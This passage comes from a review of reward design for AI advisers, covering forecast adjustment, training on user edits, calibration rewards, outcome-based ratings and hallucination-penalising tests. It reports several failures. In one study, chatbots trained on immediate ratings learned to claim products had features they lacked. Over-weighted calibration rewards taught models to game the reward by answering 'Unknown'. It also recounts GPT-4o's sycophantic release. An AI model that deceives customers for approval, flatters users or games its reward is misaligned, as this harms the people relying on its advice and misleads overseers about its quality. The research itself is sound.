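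Some simple arithmetic shows how much knowledge an adjustment needs. Let d be the user's change to a forecast, and e the amount by which the outcome turns out to differ from the original forecast. The change alters the squared error by

(e − d)² − e² = d² − 2de.

Users' changes to forecasts reduce the mean squared error only if the average of d × e is more than half the average of d², where d is the change and e is the outcome minus the original forecast. Suppose a manager always raises the forecast by 10. The changes help if outcomes exceed the original forecasts by 6 on average, but do harm if the average is only 4, even though the manager was right about the direction. An organisation with records of past changes and outcomes could apply only part of each change. In the second case, it would do best to raise the forecasts by 4.

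Beating the model over a short period is weak evidence of such knowledge. In the bicycle experiment, 68 people had smaller average errors than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that seeing the predictions helped people find and correct the model's weaknesses. But of the 165 people who could change the predictions, only about 41% beat the model, while small random changes would beat it almost half the time over 20 predictions.

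Tight limits also prevent the adjustments most likely to be useful. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and others on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors and their small ones were unnecessary. If a cancelled concert will cost a hotel 40 bookings, a manager who can change the forecast by at most 10 can correct only a quarter of the error, while a manager with no new information can still make small changes to every forecast. A better rule might allow large changes when the user names a fact the model lacks, and small ones or none otherwise. None of these experiments tested that rule.

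Involving users earlier might reduce needless changes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites studies in which letting users choose the model and its settings increased their satisfaction and reduced their later adjustments. This is consistent with the benefit Cheng and Chouldechova found from letting people choose the training algorithm.

Adjustment could be particularly useful after a run of errors. A doubtful overseer can rely more on their own judgement for a while but still see the adviser's answers and notice if it recovers. Adjustment could also keep people using an adviser that really is broken, especially if a tight limit on adjustments prevents them from correcting its advice.

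### Editing a language model's drafts

People who write with language models can usually edit the result, and many prefer to. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 58 participants said they preferred to edit a model's draft, 20 to write without AI, and 3 to use the draft unedited. Participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) were almost always dissatisfied with the AI's drafts, but most revised them or asked for another instead of giving up. Those who used little of the AI's text were more likely to disengage.

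People therefore often respond to a disappointing draft by working more with the model rather than abandoning it. But neither study compared editable drafts with drafts that people had to accept or reject whole, so neither shows that editing keeps people from leaving. Their tasks also had no single correct answer to judge the edits against.

The freedom to edit may make people less careful about what they accept. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people writing with a model that favoured one side of an issue. They felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. One participant who disagreed with the model accepted a few of its suggestions while thinking about how to delete them. The paper suggests this sense of control may have hidden the model's influence over which ideas people wrote about.

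### Training on users' edits

When a user edits an answer, the developer can train a reward model to prefer the edited version to the original. An edit is more informative than a thumbs-down because it includes the user's idea of a better answer. None of the studies above trained a model on edits, so the effects on training are inferred from how people edit.

Training on users' edits would improve the model when users have information it lacks, such as a current address to replace an outdated one. It could make the model worse when users edit as Sele and Chugunova's participants did, because the edited forecasts would be less accurate than the originals and the model would receive the least correction where it was most wrong. Many edits also have nothing to do with accuracy. Participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* often changed drafts to sound more like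 themselves, and a reward model could treat such style preferences as corrections.

When users leave an answer unedited, it is also unclear whether they agree with it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited an AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. They made so many fewer and smaller edits than expected that the researchers changed their planned analysis. Some writers may have been satisfied, and others may have settled for something close enough. A developer who treated every unedited answer as approved would count both groups as endorsing the answer.

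Repeatedly training a model on users' edits could gradually pull it towards what they already believe. Suppose the model forecasts 50, users on average believe the answer is 40, and they move each forecast a fifth of the way towards their belief, so the first edits average 2 points. If the developer retrains the model on the edited forecasts after each round, it will forecast 48 after one round and about 41 after ten. A limit of 2 points per edit would not slow this.

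If the true answer is 40, the model's error has almost disappeared. If it is 60, the error has nearly doubled, from 10 to 19. In both cases, the average edit has shrunk from 2 points to about 0.2, so a developer who judged the model by how little users changed its answers would see the same improvement. The developer could tell the two cases apart only by checking the forecasts against the outcomes.

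## Training on outcomes and calibration instead of immediate approval

Thumbs ratings and edits record what users think of an answer when they first read it. Developers can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, or collect ratings after users have seen how the advice turned out. They can also change the tests they use to compare models and decide which to release.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

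Under a proper scoring rule, an adviser does best on average by stating its true confidence. One such rule uses the squared gap behind the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

Suppose an adviser's score is 1 minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An adviser with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.79 if it says 70%, 0.75 if it says 50%, and 0.70 if it claims certainty. Misstating confidence lowers the expected score by the square of the misstatement, so saying 75% instead of 70% lowers it by only 0.0025, while claiming certainty lowers it by 0.09.

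This reward has a serious flaw if the adviser also chooses the answer. An adviser that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns a perfect 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fixed this by rewarding correctness as well:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

An adviser that honestly states its chance p of being right has an expected score of p − p(1 − p), or p². This score is 0.49 when p is 70% and zero for a deliberate error, so the adviser does best to give its most probable answer and state its true confidence.

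The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from many questions so that the model would often be unsure. They trained another copy on 15,000 maths problems. For comparison, they also trained models that were rewarded only for correctness. The calibration error below is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

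| Training task and test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Calibration error | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 37 | 62.1% | 3 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.9% | 46 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Maths, same task | 72.9% | 26 | 72.7% | 10 |
| Maths, five other tests | 52.5% | 49 | 50.9% | 25 |

The correctness-only figures in the first row are what we would expect from a model that gave near-100% confidence for every answer and was right 63% of the time. The combined reward removed almost all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks, though, the calibration error was still above 20 points, so a user could not treat the stated confidence as accurate.

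Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues only told the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 37 to 34 points. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did better than this prompting. In maths, it matched the combined reward's calibration error and was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but this approach requires training and running a second large model.

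### When a calibration reward makes a model give up

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared many versions of the reward on small open models. The table shows one model's accuracy on a modified version of HotpotQA.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
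|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and calibration, equal weight | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Calibration with double weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Calibration only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With double weight on calibration, a model that answers and reports its true chance p of being right earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns zero, and some models learned to do this. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hardest questions. Too much weight on calibration can therefore make an adviser very reluctant to answer, even if no user has punished it for errors.

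The amount of harm varies by task. The double-weighted reward barely affected accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. On that second set, a different reward that should have been safe in theory cut accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%. Developers therefore have to check accuracy as well as calibration after training.

A developer who combines a calibration reward with user approval also has to balance their weights. In the earlier example of a model that was right 60% of the time, raters' preference for confident answers added 0.24 points to a claim of certainty. Under the scoring rule, that claim lowers the expected score by (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16 points, compared with reporting 60% confidence. The model therefore scores higher by reporting its confidence honestly only if calibration has more than 1.5 times the weight of approval. Correctness would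 also need at least as much weight as calibration, or the model could again gain by giving up.

### Rating advice after its consequences

A scoring rule needs an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. For advice about what to buy or which course to take, developers can instead ask people to rate the advice after seeing the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated outcomes, mainly in an online shop.

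In each scenario, a chatbot could see the prices and features of three products. A large language model played a customer who had a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. The model chose a product or none, and compared two chatbots' service. In one version, it judged the service right after the conversation. In the other, it first learned the outcome, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution. The researchers used these judgements to train small Llama models.

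A separate score measured real usefulness. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. During training on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while usefulness fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When training used ratings given after the outcome, both satisfaction and usefulness rose.

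Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people, assigning half to each. They calculated the regret rate from whether buyers chose to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
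| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The gap in immediate satisfaction is small enough that it could be due to chance. A developer who compared the chatbots only on those ratings would have had no reason to avoid the one that misled its customers.

Simulated outcomes can work even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by being persuasive. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. A false claim that one does gets a rating of 5 at first and 1 once the customer learns the truth, while an honest answer gets 3. If the simulator wrongly confirms the false claim 20% of the time, the claim averages 1.8, which is still below the honest answer's 3. The false claim would average more than 3 only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time.

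The training also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on outcomes, but was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Sycophancy changed less. The shop was an easy setting, though, because each customer had one fixed requirement and the product either met it or didn't. The raters in training were also language models rather than people.

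Rating advice by its outcome can favour caution. People in the study who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they would not have blamed a chatbot that wrongly told them no product was suitable. Telling customers what they missed would correct this. One version of the researchers' simulations included full information about the outcome.

When users rate advice after seeing how it turned out, those who punish visible errors too heavily will pass that habit on to the model. If they count losses double, for example, training will favour a small sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. Where the result can be measured, developers can avoid this by rewarding the result instead of the user's reaction to it.

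### Tests that give credit for admitting doubt

Developers also compare models by their scores on public tests, which can encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

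p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

This proposal is closely related to the scoring-rule rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging such a test over many thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence. Suppose the examiner draws the threshold t at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (a density of 2(1 − t)), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², the same reward as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

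Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to reduce false answers. They gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent.

| Model | Plain accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score with a stated 1-point penalty, without → with safeguard |
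|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's plain accuracy but raised its score once errors carried a penalty. This happened even when a 1-point penalty was hidden from the models, with GPT-5's score rising from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty has a different benefit, because the model can adjust to it. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when it was told about the penalty, compared with 0.05 when it wasn't. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

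Kalai and colleagues cite a published score of this kind, the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each error. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that scoring answers only as correct, incorrect or "I don't know" leaves out phrases such as "I would guess". A model could therefore abstain at the right times and still be badly calibrated when it answers. At a threshold of 75%, a given answer gets the same score whether the model is 76% or 99% sure of it.

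### Checks for sycophancy before release

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI's published guidelines already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic" when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its safety review and announce even subtle changes to its models, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* adds that problems with a model's behaviour would block a launch, as other safety risks do.

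The power to block a launch is the most important of these changes, because without it the company could overrule a new test as it overruled its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o. But the company had only promised these changes, and the accounts include no threshold for how much sycophancy would stop a release.

A good test also has to include users who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone will pass. Some conversations should begin with real mistakes by the model. A user who has just caught two errors may dispute a correct third answer, and a model that has learned to please will probably give in, which a test made up of single questions would not detect.

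### Questions without a clear outcome

Many requests for advice have no answer that a grader could mark, because nobody can say with certainty whether, for example, a person should have left a job or ended a relationship. Developers can train calibration on trivia and maths and hope it carries over to such questions, but the errors of more than 20 points on unfamiliar tests suggest that much of it may not.

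Outcomes that do arrive often have several causes. A new business can fail because of bad advice, a recession or its owner's illness. Suppose good advice raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. A developer would need to follow nearly 400 businesses that received the advice and as many that didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the results took two years, the developer might have replaced the model by then.

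An outcome also shows only what happened after the choice the user made. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message sent to one department. The result shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other department would have been right. Doctors are similarly unsure what the biopsies they didn't order would have shown.

Even questions with clear answers need accurate grading, and Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can distort a model's confidence. If a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, a model that is right 95% of the time gets the most reward by stating about 90% confidence. Graders who miss persuasive mistakes would instead push the model toward overconfidence.

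### Users who prefer a more agreeable rival

A well-calibrated model can give better advice and still lose users to a sycophantic one. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they were more likely to use the sycophantic model again. Small differences in retention add up. If a calibrated model keeps 93% of its users each month and a sycophantic one keeps 95%, after two years the sycophantic model's remaining share of its original users will be about two thirds larger.

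*Adam Newgas's Shortform* says that many users asked for the old model back when OpenAI made its models less sycophantic. This is weak evidence that they missed the flattery, because Newgas thinks the launch also left users with lower limits and worse models. A developer that trains on outcomes while its competitors train on approval still takes a commercial risk. Published tests that penalise errors could reduce that risk by giving customers another way to compare models.

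None of these methods changes how an overseer reacts to a run of errors. The two HotpotQA models were about equally accurate, so if their errors are independent, each has about an even chance of making three errors in a row within 20 questions. The calibrated model would have reported lower confidence in many of those answers, which gives an attentive overseer a reason to keep using it. But neither Damani and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested whether people keep such an adviser after several mistakes, and LeClerc's road-salting experiment did not show that calibrated probabilities protect trust.
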